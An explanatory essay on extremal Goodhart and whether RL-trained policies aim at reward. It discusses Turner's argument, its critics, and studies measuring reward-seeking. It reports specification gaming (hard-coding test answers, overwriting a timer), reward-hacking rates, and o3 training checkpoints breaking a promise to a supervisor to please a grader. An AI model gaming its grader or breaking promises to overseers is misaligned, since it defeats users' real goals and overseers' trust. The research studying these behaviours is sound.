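# Whether extremal Goodhart applies to learned policies that do not maximize their reward

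## Proxies, policies and the argument in question

Extremal Goodhart is a way in which a proxy can fail. People choose a proxy, something they can measure, because it rises and falls with what they want in the cases they have seen. They then select hard for high values of the proxy, which leads them to cases unlike the earlier ones, where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. The problem is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

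The idea matters in artificial intelligence because developers train systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well on a proxy, which is rarely exactly what they want. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and others have questioned a premise of the seemingly natural expectation that enough training on a proxy will produce extreme behaviour nobody intended. They think the most common kind of reinforcement learning does not produce systems that aim at reward. If they are right, one might conclude that extremal Goodhart is mainly a hazard of systems that search for high scores, and that learned systems fail in some other way under untested conditions.

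### Reward, policies and planners

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a policy as a mapping from perceived states to actions. Usually the mapping gives probabilities over actions, and the system samples its action from them.

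Vladimir Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay based on a talk he gave in 2019, describes designers who put an agent in a series of mazes and reward it for finding and reaching the exit door. The policy is what the agent has learned to do at each junction, given what it can see. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that takes in observations and outputs action probabilities. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

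Model-based reinforcement learning uses a model of the environment to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, model-based methods first need the probabilities of moving from one state to another and then often run a planning algorithm on them, while model-free methods learn a policy directly from observations.

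The most relevant model-free methods here are policy gradients, a family that includes REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization (PPO). The current policy acts for a while, and the training algorithm records its actions and the reward that followed. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make the actions followed by higher reward more likely in similar situations, and the process repeats. Mikulik points out that reward is normally used only in the adjustment, so the policy chooses its actions independently of the reward signal.

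A planner, by contrast, uses its score when choosing actions. It considers candidate sequences of actions, predicts with its model where each would lead, scores the predicted outcomes and carries out the sequence that scores highest. In the maze, it would trace routes on an internal map and take the one it predicts will end at the exit, and it would repeat this process for every maze.

Planning is one kind of run-time search, which means comparing candidates by a score while the system is in use. A simpler kind is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model drafts n answers and a scoring program keeps the one it rates highest. Many systems use both a learned policy and run-time search, and *Learning to Play* also covers methods that combine learning with planning. The distinction between learned policies and search therefore applies more cleanly to parts of a system than to whole systems.

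### What extremal Goodhart is

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail when people optimize for it, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) set them out more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. They describe a system with possible states s. A regulator has a goal G(s) but does not know it well enough to act on it, so acts on a proxy M(s) instead. The regulator picks a threshold c and permits only the states where M(s) is at least c. This restriction is a selection pressure, and raising c makes it stronger.

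Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection on M pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. Garrabrant's example is height and basketball. Taller people tend to be better players, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The correlation among people of ordinary height would not have predicted how well he could play.

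Manheim and Garrabrant separate two forms of extremal Goodhart. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that is accurate enough in the observed region. In their example, someone assumes a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed data, and selection then moves towards values where those terms are large. In a change of regime, the proxy may be exactly right in the observed region, but a different process produces the goal elsewhere. Their example is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a relation learned correctly at low altitudes can be wrong higher up.

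Regressional Goodhart is a milder effect that arises whenever a proxy equals the goal plus noise. The cases with the highest proxy values tend to have positive noise, so their true values fall short of their proxy values. Under this effect alone, the case with the highest proxy value is still the best choice in expectation, but under extremal Goodhart it can be the worst one available.

### A toy example

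Let the true value of some quantity x be G(x) = 10x − x². Nobody knows this formula. An analyst has measured the true value at x = 0 and x = 2, found 0 and 16, and drawn a straight line between them, which gives the proxy M(x) = 8x. Between 0 and 2 the line is a good guide, never wrong by more than 1. Outside that range the two functions separate:

| x | Proxy M(x) = 8x | True value G(x) = 10x − x² |
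|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 |
| 8 | 64 | 16 |
| 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 12 | 96 | −24 |

If the available options run from 0 to 2, choosing the one with the highest proxy value gives x = 2, which is also the option with the highest true value. If they run from 0 to 12, the same rule gives x = 12, where the proxy value is 96 and the true value is −24. Beyond x = 5, raising the proxy further lowers the true value, a regime researchers call overoptimization.

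The threshold version behaves the same way. Suppose every x from 0 to 12 is equally likely. Without selection, the average true value is 12. Allowing only states with a proxy value of at least 16 raises the average to about 12.7. A threshold of 40 lowers it to about 8.7, and a threshold of 80 to about −11.3. So a little selection on this proxy helps, but a lot does harm.

This is model insufficiency, and a more careful analyst could have caught it with a third measurement. At x = 1 the true value is 9 but the line gives 8, and the quadratic curve through the three points is G itself. To illustrate a change of regime, suppose instead that the true value were 8x up to x = 10 and 8x − 120 beyond it. At x = 12 the proxy would again be 96 and the true value −24, but no measurement between 0 and 2 would have shown an error, because the proxy equals the true value in that range.

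### Selection without an agent that wants the proxy

The toy example contains no agent whose goal is to make 8x large. The analyst wants G and uses M only because nothing better is available, and the values of x that survive the selection have no goals. The formal definition doesn't require such an agent either. Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional and extremal Goodhart require selection pressure but no intervention by the regulator; restricting the permitted states is enough. The pressure doesn't have to come from a threshold. They also allow for processes that draw states at random while favouring certain regions, and they name evolution as an important case, since the states likely in one generation depend on those that selection kept in the previous one.

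Only some of Garrabrant's examples involve an agent that pursues the proxy. In one of these, humans evolved a taste for sugar because it was correlated with nutrition in an environment where sugar was scarce. They now seek sugar out, eat far too much of it and become less healthy. Evolution selected the taste for sugar, but consumption becomes extreme because people pursue the proxy.

His mathematical example has no such pursuer, only a procedure that samples points and compares them. The proxy and the goal are correlated and jointly follow a normal distribution, truncated to a large disc around the origin. The procedure draws some points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. At first, drawing more points finds ones with higher proxy and goal values, because the two are correlated. But the proxy is highest at a single point on the edge of the disc, where the goal is zero. If the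 radius is 10, a point with a proxy value of 6 can have a goal value as high as 8, while a point with a proxy value of 9.9 can have at most about 1.4. With enough draws, the boundary determines which point is selected, and the correlation stops mattering.

### Three meanings of "maximizes reward"

Whether a learned policy can suffer this failure seems to depend on whether it maximizes its reward, a phrase with at least three meanings. Textbooks often don't specify which one they intend. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for example, says "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent." This describes the task engineers have set if "the agent" means the training algorithm, but if it means the finished policy, the sentence makes a much less obvious claim about what a particular neural network pursues.

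In one meaning, the policy *attains* the highest possible reward, and theorists call such a policy optimal. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024), a paper on how to specify rewards, gives the usual definition: an optimal policy maximizes the expected discounted future reward from every state. This is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The definition concerns only results. For a small enough maze, a table that lists the right turn at every junction is an optimal policy, though nothing in the table could have reward as its aim.

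In another sense, the policy *aims at* reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls a system a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without getting reward. For example, it would choose the reward that normally follows eating pizza, without the pizza, over eating the pizza and getting no reward. The definition depends on what the system chooses when reward and task completion are separate options, which hardly ever happens in ordinary training. It does not require the system to represent reward explicitly or run a search for it.

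In the remaining meaning, training *selected* the policy for reward. Mikulik uses "optimised" for this and "optimising" for aiming at something. Engineers can heavily optimize a bottle cap for its purpose without the cap optimizing for anything. Evolution selected humans for replication, and humans have goals, but replication is generally not one of them. If it were, Mikulik notes, donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular. So a system selected for some quantity may have no aims, or may have aims that only correlated with that quantity in the past.

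*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay, uses the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a network that rates outputs. Training selects a pattern of computation inside the agent when that pattern gains influence over what the agent does. Several different motivations would do equally well under the essay's simplified picture of training, so knowing that training selected for reward does not settle which one it produced. The agent might want reward. It might want something far in the future and collect reward so that its developers keep it in use. Or it might have a set of narrower drives, each active in some contexts, that together produce the same high-scoring behaviour.

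The essay also expresses doubt that real training pushes systems all the way to optimal behaviour, so selection for reward does not guarantee attaining the maximum either. An agent that aims at reward may also fall short of the maximum because it is bad at getting reward.

### The argument in four steps

The case for thinking that learned policies mostly escape extremal Goodhart runs like this:

1. Model-free training yields policies that do not aim at reward.
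2. Extremal Goodhart needs something that aims at the proxy.
3. So proxy-breaking extremes arise mainly in planners and search.
4. What is left, when a learned policy goes beyond its tested range, is goal misgeneralization.

Step 1 is Turner's claim, in which "maximizes reward" means aiming at reward. He denies that selection for high reward during training is enough to make policies likely to be reward optimizers, but he does not dispute that this selection occurs. In a note added to the essay in September 2023, he places it in the setting of model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. He presents the claim as a prediction about what such training will generally produce and allows that some agents may come to value reward strongly.

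The link to Goodhart comes in at step 2, which Turner's essay does not discuss. The toy example shows why someone might believe this step. Suppose a policy has learned to choose values of x near 2 because those choices brought the most reward in training. If x can later go up to 12, the policy may well keep choosing values near 2, since no part of it is looking for a larger 8x. A planner that uses the formula 8x and can choose freely would choose 12. On this view, getting from the observed region to the extreme requires something that deliberately seeks higher values.

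Step 3 follows if both of these hold and if planners and other search procedures do aim at their score. The word "mainly" allows for mixed cases such as learned search, where training, rather than a programmer, produces a search procedure inside a network. A policy with such a procedure would be model-free by its training but would act somewhat like a planner in use. If the score it searched on were the proxy, the policy would presumably count as a planner in this argument.

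Step 4 concerns the tested range, meaning the levels of capability and the kinds of situation in which someone has checked the system. In goal misgeneralization, a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. An example would be an agent that trained in mazes where every exit door was red and then seeks out red objects in mazes with blue exits. *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gave the first empirical demonstrations of this failure. Under step 4, it is the only failure that remains once extremal Goodhart is ruled out.

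The steps need different kinds of support. Both experiment and theory can help establish what policies aim at after model-free training and how they fail in unfamiliar conditions. Whether extremal Goodhart requires an aim depends partly on how it is defined and partly on how real training processes reach extreme states. One can therefore accept everything Turner says about reward and still reject the conclusion by rejecting step 2.

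Much practical advice depends on the answer. Turner tells researchers to stop worrying about finding "outer objectives", in effect reward functions, that are safe to maximize, and to concentrate on what training builds inside the agent. A developer who accepts all four steps would look for failures mainly in new situations, such as new mazes, new users or new kinds of task. A developer who thinks that training can itself push a policy to extreme values of the proxy would also keep the situation fixed, continue training on the same reward, and check whether an independent measure of the goal begins to fall while the reward is still rising.

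## The claim that reward is not the optimization target

Step 1, that model-free training yields policies that do not aim at reward, comes from Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wrote the essay to oppose a view he had met in textbooks and well-known writing on AI risk. His March 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* gives an example from *Superintelligence*, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning methods typically involve creating "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". Bostrom inferred that such systems tend towards wireheading, which means taking control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. If Bostrom is right, aiming at reward is part of being a reinforcement learner, and there is little need to check whether a particular network does so.

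Turner makes three claims in response, though he only separated them clearly in 2025. The first is that it is not true by definition that a trained policy aims at reward. The second is that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. They work more like a schedule of reinforcement, which determines what training builds inside the network. The third is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Step 1 depends on this third claim, which is much harder to defend than the first.

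### How reward enters the update

Turner starts from what the training algorithm does with the reward. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method and shows this most clearly. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, considered networks of units that choose their outputs at random, with probabilities that depend on the input and on adjustable weights. After each trial, the algorithm changes each weight w by

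Δw = α (r − b) e, where e = ∂ ln g / ∂w.

Here r is the reward for the trial. The baseline b is often a running average of recent rewards, so r − b is positive when the trial went better than usual. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the size of the steps. Williams calls e the characteristic eligibility. It measures how the logarithm of g, the probability the unit gave to the output it actually produced, would change if the weight w increased slightly. The sign of e therefore gives the direction in which to move w to make that output more likely for the same input. The update moves w in that direction if r − b is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

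Suppose a single unit decides whether a cleaning robot picks up trash. The unit's input x is 1 when trash is in view and 0 otherwise, and the robot picks the trash up with probability p, the logistic function of wx. The rule for this unit becomes Δw = α (r − b)(y − p)x, where y is 1 if the robot picked the trash up and 0 if it did not. Let α be 0.5 and let p start at 0.30 when trash is in view. The table shows one trial in which the robot picks the trash up.

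| Reward r | Baseline b | Change in w | New probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.35 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.175 | 0.26 |

The robot did the same thing in the same situation in every row. The reward only affected how far the weight moved and in which direction. If no trash had been in view, x would have been 0 and the weight would not have moved. The finished robot computes p from w and x, so engineers could disconnect the reward after training and the robot would still pick up trash as before.

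For tasks with many steps, Williams sums the eligibilities over all steps and multiplies the total by a single reward given at the end. Lecturers at Stanford (2026) describe this kind of update as an "imitation gradient, but weighted by reward". An imitation gradient makes a demonstrator's actions more likely. Here the policy copies its own past actions instead, and the reward determines how strongly it copies each one.

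Training still depends on reward. Williams proved that the average update never points towards lower expected reward, and that with a single learning rate α, it is exactly α times the gradient of expected reward. In the example, if picking up trash pays 1 and ignoring it pays 0, the average change with no baseline is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which is 0.5 times the slope of expected reward, 0.21. He also describes the objective as searching all possible weights for the point where expected reward is highest.

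The mathematics therefore shows that training pushes the policy towards higher reward and that the policy can do well without representing reward, but not that it will lack such a representation. A large network can produce high-reward actions in many ways, including by predicting which action will bring reward. Turner defines a reward optimizer by its choices, so a policy could also meet his definition without explicitly representing reward. His claim needs a further premise about what training is likely to produce.

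### Which computations training strengthens

That premise is that training mostly builds on the computations already at work when the reward arrives, so the same reward can produce different motivations depending on what the learner was already thinking. In Turner's example, a person going out for pizza with friends thinks that it will be fun to see them and that the pizza shop is nearby. The taste of the pizza triggers reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have grown stronger, and the person would have moved some way towards caring about reward itself.

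Turner's main example is a system that learns to put trash away. A person presses a button whenever the system drops trash in a can, and each press triggers an update. Turner calls the reward a "cognition-updater" because he thinks the word "reward" suggests something pleasant that any learner would want. The early updates strengthen computations for recognizing trash and grabbing it. Later the system becomes capable enough to understand that the button causes the updates, and it considers pressing the button itself. Pressing it would make the system more likely to press it again in future. Turner asks why the system would want that, when training has strengthened computations about trash but none that favour plans because they lead to reward.

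Turner adds that the system would have a reason not to press the button. If it cares about trash being in cans, it can foresee that pressing the button would gradually make it care about the button, and then less trash would end up in cans. He expects the same reasoning to hold for most goals a system might acquire. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the essay, remarked that the system might still take control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, but he classed that as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

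One objection is that the system might think about reward from the start, and that training would then strengthen those thoughts. Turner replied in 2022 that if the trash happened to be in a blue room, one could equally worry about thoughts of making the wall blue. This comparison seems weak because the system's actions affect its reward but not the colour of the wall, so only predictions of reward can help it choose between actions. Reward is also common to all the tasks in a varied training programme. Turner acknowledges that training on both mazes and sonnets might therefore strengthen reward-based computations, while task-specific ones would be strengthened only in their own contexts. He still thinks that reward would be only one of many possible motivations behind the same behaviour.

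Turner's prediction depends partly on how engineers arrange the training, which also limits what the example can show. If the system presses the button by accident while exploring, the update will make it more likely to do so again, and Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can understand what pressing it would do.

Turner also corrected the essay in November 2022. He had originally written that reward in policy-gradient methods reinforces the computations that came before it, and he now says this is not true in general. The update changes the weights in whatever way makes an action more likely, which need not strengthen the computation that produced the action. He still thinks networks learn most easily by extending concepts they already have, as when someone who runs from wolves sees a bear and learns to run from large furry animals. This is plausible, but it is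 an empirical claim about neural networks and does not follow from the REINFORCE equation.

### Why convergence theorems do not settle the matter

Convergence theorems give conditions under which a reinforcement learning algorithm must reach an optimal policy, so someone might object that reinforcement learning has already been proved to produce reward maximizers. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of estimated values for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. A large reward in a distant state raises the values of the states next to it, then of the states next to those, until it affects the choice of action at the starting point.

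Turner argues that if a theorem of this kind applied to people, their own learning would force them to become drug addicts. Cocaine on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, so its value would propagate back to wherever they were, and they would set off to get it. People do not behave like this because most of them have never tried cocaine, so their learning has no reward from it to propagate. Value iteration starts with a complete model of the environment, but an algorithm that learns from experience has to gather this information by trying things. The usual guarantees for such an algorithm assume that it tries every action in every state many times. A real system that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to real agents.

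The guarantees for REINFORCE were weaker to begin with. Williams wrote that the algorithm need not settle at a local maximum of expected reward, though one might expect it to. In a simple version with two actions, it eventually commits to one of them, and there is always some chance that it commits to the worse one, even though the average update favours the better one throughout. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a June 2023 post by Turner, describes a related problem with PPO, which penalizes exploration by updating against actions that are not known to beat its current estimate of how well the policy does.

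The theorems would matter a great deal if their conditions held. A policy that was optimal from every state, including states with the reward button in reach, would press the button whenever that gave more reward, and so would meet Turner's behavioural definition. Turner seems right that training does not explore nearly enough to guarantee such a policy. But limited exploration only protects against sources of reward that training never finds. A coding system may well discover by trial and error that it can score highly by writing the expected test answers into its program, and the argument about exploration does not rule out training reinforcing that behaviour.

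### The selection argument

The selection argument does not require policies to be optimal. Training selects policies for high reward, so surely the selected policies will aim at reward.

Turner first replies that the selection argument would prove too much, since evolution, as in Mikulik's example, selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. This counterexample shows that "selected for X" does not entail "aims at X", but it does not show that policies selected for reward will aim at something else. Turner acknowledges this, and writes that even if training did produce reward optimizers, the selection argument alone would be too weak to show that it would.

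His other reply is more specific to machine learning. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Then selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. In general, selecting for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies reward in training, and there should be many such things. So selection does not favor policies that aim at reward over policies that aim at one of these other things.

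This holds only where reward coincides exactly with the policy's goal. Suppose that training uses 100 mazes and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. A policy that seeks exits and a policy that seeks reward both get 100, so the rewards don't distinguish them. Now suppose that in 10 of the mazes a faulty sensor gives a reward of 2 for stopping in a tiled corner. The exit-seeking policy still gets 100. A policy that stops in the tiled corner in those 10 mazes and goes to the exit in the rest gets 110. If exploration finds the corner often enough, the updates will favour that policy, although it reaches the exit in only 90 mazes.

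A policy can collect 110 just by having a habit of stopping in tiled corners. One that aimed at reward and knew about the sensor would also collect 110, so this case does not show that selection favours reward optimizers. But training has still moved the policy towards a higher proxy score and a worse result. Neither of Turner's replies rules this out, because both concern what the surviving policy aims at and do not change the fact that it survived because of its score.

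*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), which examines when optimizing a proxy could lead to worse behaviour, uses "optimizing" to mean running a search process, such as stochastic gradient descent, that produces a sequence of candidate policies. The process need not reach even a local optimum. In this sense, the training algorithm optimizes the proxy however the policies work internally. Turner thinks it is still useful to consider which policies training selects for, though mostly to generate possible failures, and that one should then check their plausibility by asking how training would actually produce them.

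### Scope and critics

The September 2023 note explicitly restricts the essay to model-free policy gradients. The 2022 text was vaguer about this limit. In it, Turner wrote that he had started from such methods and had also considered a few model-based setups, and he thought that the key lessons carried over. He allowed that the choice of algorithm might affect what a policy ends up valuing, but he did not think it affected his claim that reward is a source of updates rather than a statement of preferences, provided that the algorithm uses reward to compute local updates. Some critics object that the restriction leaves out the most worrying systems, such as AlphaZero and other model-based agents, which search for high-value actions while they run. The restricted claim still covers a large part of current practice, since developers mostly use variants of policy gradients when they apply reinforcement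 learning to language models.

Several early readers thought that the essay conflated two questions. One suggested distinguishing the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy, and not saying what "the agent" optimizes, since that could mean either. Humans do not aim at genetic fitness, but it would be odd to tell biologists that evolution does not select for it. Similarly, a researcher who says that reinforcement learning maximizes reward may be right about the algorithm. The distinction fits Williams's mathematics, in which the algorithm searches the space of weights for maximum expected reward. It also removes much of the disagreement, though probably not all. Turner reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, seemed to claim in a talk that trained policies will by default maximize reward outside the situations they trained in. Another reader suspected that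 the two had misunderstood each other. Turner thought that Bengio had meant the stronger claim, about policies, and found Bengio's later clarifications hard to reconcile with his slides.

The same critic also argued that a sufficiently intelligent policy will have a concept of reward, because it will understand machine learning and its own situation. It may also value reward as a means to other ends, such as avoiding changes to its values. If so, there is some reason to expect that it could come to value reward for its own sake, unless very different processes produce the two kinds of value. Turner agreed that such policies would think about reward, but maintained that this does not automatically make reward a final goal.

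In May 2023, Max H, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, offered a narrower restatement: running a policy produced by current reinforcement learning does not necessarily give a system that acts to maximize the reward function. He found this more obviously true than Turner's wording, but less interesting. The restatement would hold even if such systems usually maximized reward, so it refutes the view that reward maximization follows by definition but cannot support step 1, which needs a claim about what training generally produces. Max H added that people who design learning algorithms want systems that get high reward, and keep the methods that produce them. He guessed that a maze-solving policy trained with Dreamer, a powerful model-based method, would look more like a reward maximizer than the policies in earlier maze experiments, whose designers had only needed something good enough to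 study.

A later commenter, who had taught REINFORCE to students, agreed that people often confuse how training selects a policy with how the policy chooses its actions, but he also warned of the opposite mistake. Someone who thinks of policy gradients only as making some actions more likely may conclude that they can never produce a system that plans or optimizes, even though a simple update rule does not imply a simple policy.

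### Reward hacking and the follow-up of December 2025

By 2025, language models were often getting high scores by means their developers had not intended, which is usually called reward hacking, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his essay. He answered in a follow-up on 19 December 2025. He traces part of the confusion to a 2016 definition of reward hacking by Dario Amodei and colleagues that covered two different things.

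In reward optimization, a system tries to increase its reward for its own sake. It might overwrite its reward function to always return the largest possible number, or search while in use for the input that its reward model scores highest. In specification gaming, a system scores well through an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the correct outputs for a set of tests instead of writing the function being tested. Turner holds that his essay concerned only reward optimization, and that almost all observed cases are specification gaming.

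*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares prompts for a task on which the model reward hacked in 80% of attempts. Asking it not to cheat left the rate at 80%, and asking it not to reward hack lowered the rate to 70%. When the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. These figures suggest that the behaviour is hard to remove by instruction, but they do not show why the model did it.

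Turner's main evidence against reward optimization is an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He concedes that the experiment tests only for tampering. A model could also choose ordinary actions because they maximize reward, and he knows of no reliable way to detect that. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase common in text about AI, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake.

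The boundary between the two categories is also less clear than the examples suggest. One reader described a model that had to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This looks like tampering with the measurement, but another reader argued that it is still specification gaming because the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function. The 2022 definition does not obviously settle such cases. A model that hard-codes test answers gets the reward without doing the task its developers intended, which sounds like the choice that marks a reward optimizer. Turner can reply that the model may be aiming to pass the tests, but then the classification depends on what counts as the task.

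Olli Järviniemi and Turner classify the same behaviour differently. Järviniemi reviewed *Reward is not the optimization target* favourably, retracted the review for a time, and then reinstated it with a clarification. He still thought Turner was right to deny that reward optimization is true by definition. But he considered various forms of reward-seeking very likely, and he gave unit-test hacking by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a real example. Turner says the same model often cuts corners and counts this as evidence of specification gaming.

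Other readers of the follow-up asked whether the distinction matters in practice. One thought the two kinds of system would behave alike except in the rare situations where a system could overwrite the reward directly. Another replied that a developer confident of having a true reward optimizer would worry less about unintended goals and more about making the reward function hard to tamper with. A third took a middle position, that recent models try to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what the grader measures than to what the user intends. If that tendency grew with capability, it could make reinforcement learning dangerous for much the same reasons as pure reward optimization.

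Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if reward-focused computations gained strength early in training, when the system would not yet know about reward. This may be true of people, who come to value friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But language models already understand what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, because they first learn to predict huge amounts of text, some of it about reinforcement learning. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed the effect of such pretraining. The correction considerably weakens the trash-collecting example, since a language model in the robot's place might already have thoughts about reward that the first updates could strengthen.

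He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He gives two reasons besides the fact that models begin reinforcement learning with the concept of reward. First, models may learn from their training text that smart AI systems always try to get reward, and then act that way once they identify themselves as such systems. Second, he now thinks it is much easier than he used to believe to give a model the goals one wants, so it would be easy to make a model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

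He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer, and he has specified what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system that, across diverse tasks, chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time when it can have only one. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructing the system to maximize reward or showing it examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns the reward. A stricter version of the prediction also requires evidence that the model was not simply acting out what it had read about misaligned AI.

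The 2022 definition did not include the requirement to influence the signal. It depended only on what a system would choose when reward and task completion conflicted. A model might reliably prefer reward to doing the task, but pursue reward only by producing whatever its grader liked, without deception or tampering. Such a model would be a reward optimizer under the 2022 definition, but it would not contradict the 2025 prediction.

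## Whether trained models come to seek reward

Step 1 is a prediction about what model-free training will produce, so it should be possible to check it against trained models, but observing their behavior in training is not enough. Suppose one coding model's goal is to make the user's program work, and another's is to get the approval of its grader, an automated process that scores its output by running a set of tests. If all working programs pass the tests and no others do, both models will write working programs and get full marks, so more tasks of this kind would not distinguish them.

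More varied tasks may not help much either. A developer who suspects that a maze agent is seeking red objects can add mazes with blue exits, where heading for red objects loses reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) warns that this remedy may fail against a model that seeks the grader's approval. Such a model will get the reward in any new task where it correctly guesses what the grader rewards. The two coding models behave differently only where the grader is wrong, and there training favours the one that follows the grader.

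A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of whether it seeks reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example in which a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should please the grader and answers 4. But a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, and long reasoning often has no clear link to the final action.

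### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They test for it by changing those beliefs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too.

The researchers use synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents set in a world where some claim is true, and the researchers train the model they are studying to predict the text. The documents describe what graders and other parties prefer, but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model being studied might simply imitate that behavior.

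Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be much easier, but a model might not believe the claims, because they are false and often odd. One is that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain kind of quotation mark. The model might also recognize the prompt as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want.

A single new belief is not enough for the measurement. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, over explicit loops. If it then writes more comprehensions, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. This kind of inference occurred in preliminary experiments. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

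The method is therefore contrastive. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the grader wants loops.

The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both parties, negative for one that sides with users, and positive for one that sides with the grader. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law, which they included as a control because it should have little effect on a model writing code. Besides comprehensions, they used two other style choices that do not affect whether a program is correct: single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail immediately.

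To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party in every case. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points between the grader and users. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. They may well be right, but the size of a single gap is then hard to interpret. Changes in the gap between versions of a model are more informative, because any bias in the documents should affect both versions.

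### The o3 checkpoints

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They came from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve the capabilities of its reasoning model o3. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released version of o3 would behave.

The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint on different combinations of parties, style choices and preferences, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party the grader was paired with. The estimated probability of an increase was 1.000, to three decimal places, for each of these three pairings. The gap changed much less in pairings without the grader.

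The increase was clear on short Python problems, but on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.17. The researchers do not know why. The model may seek reward less on these tasks, or it may recall the documents less often.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. In one task, the model needs a restricted file-editing tool to finish a programming assignment, and a supervisor will grant it the necessary rights only if it promises never to use the tool. The model can therefore finish the assignment only by breaking its promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands completing the task by any means. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts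 in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

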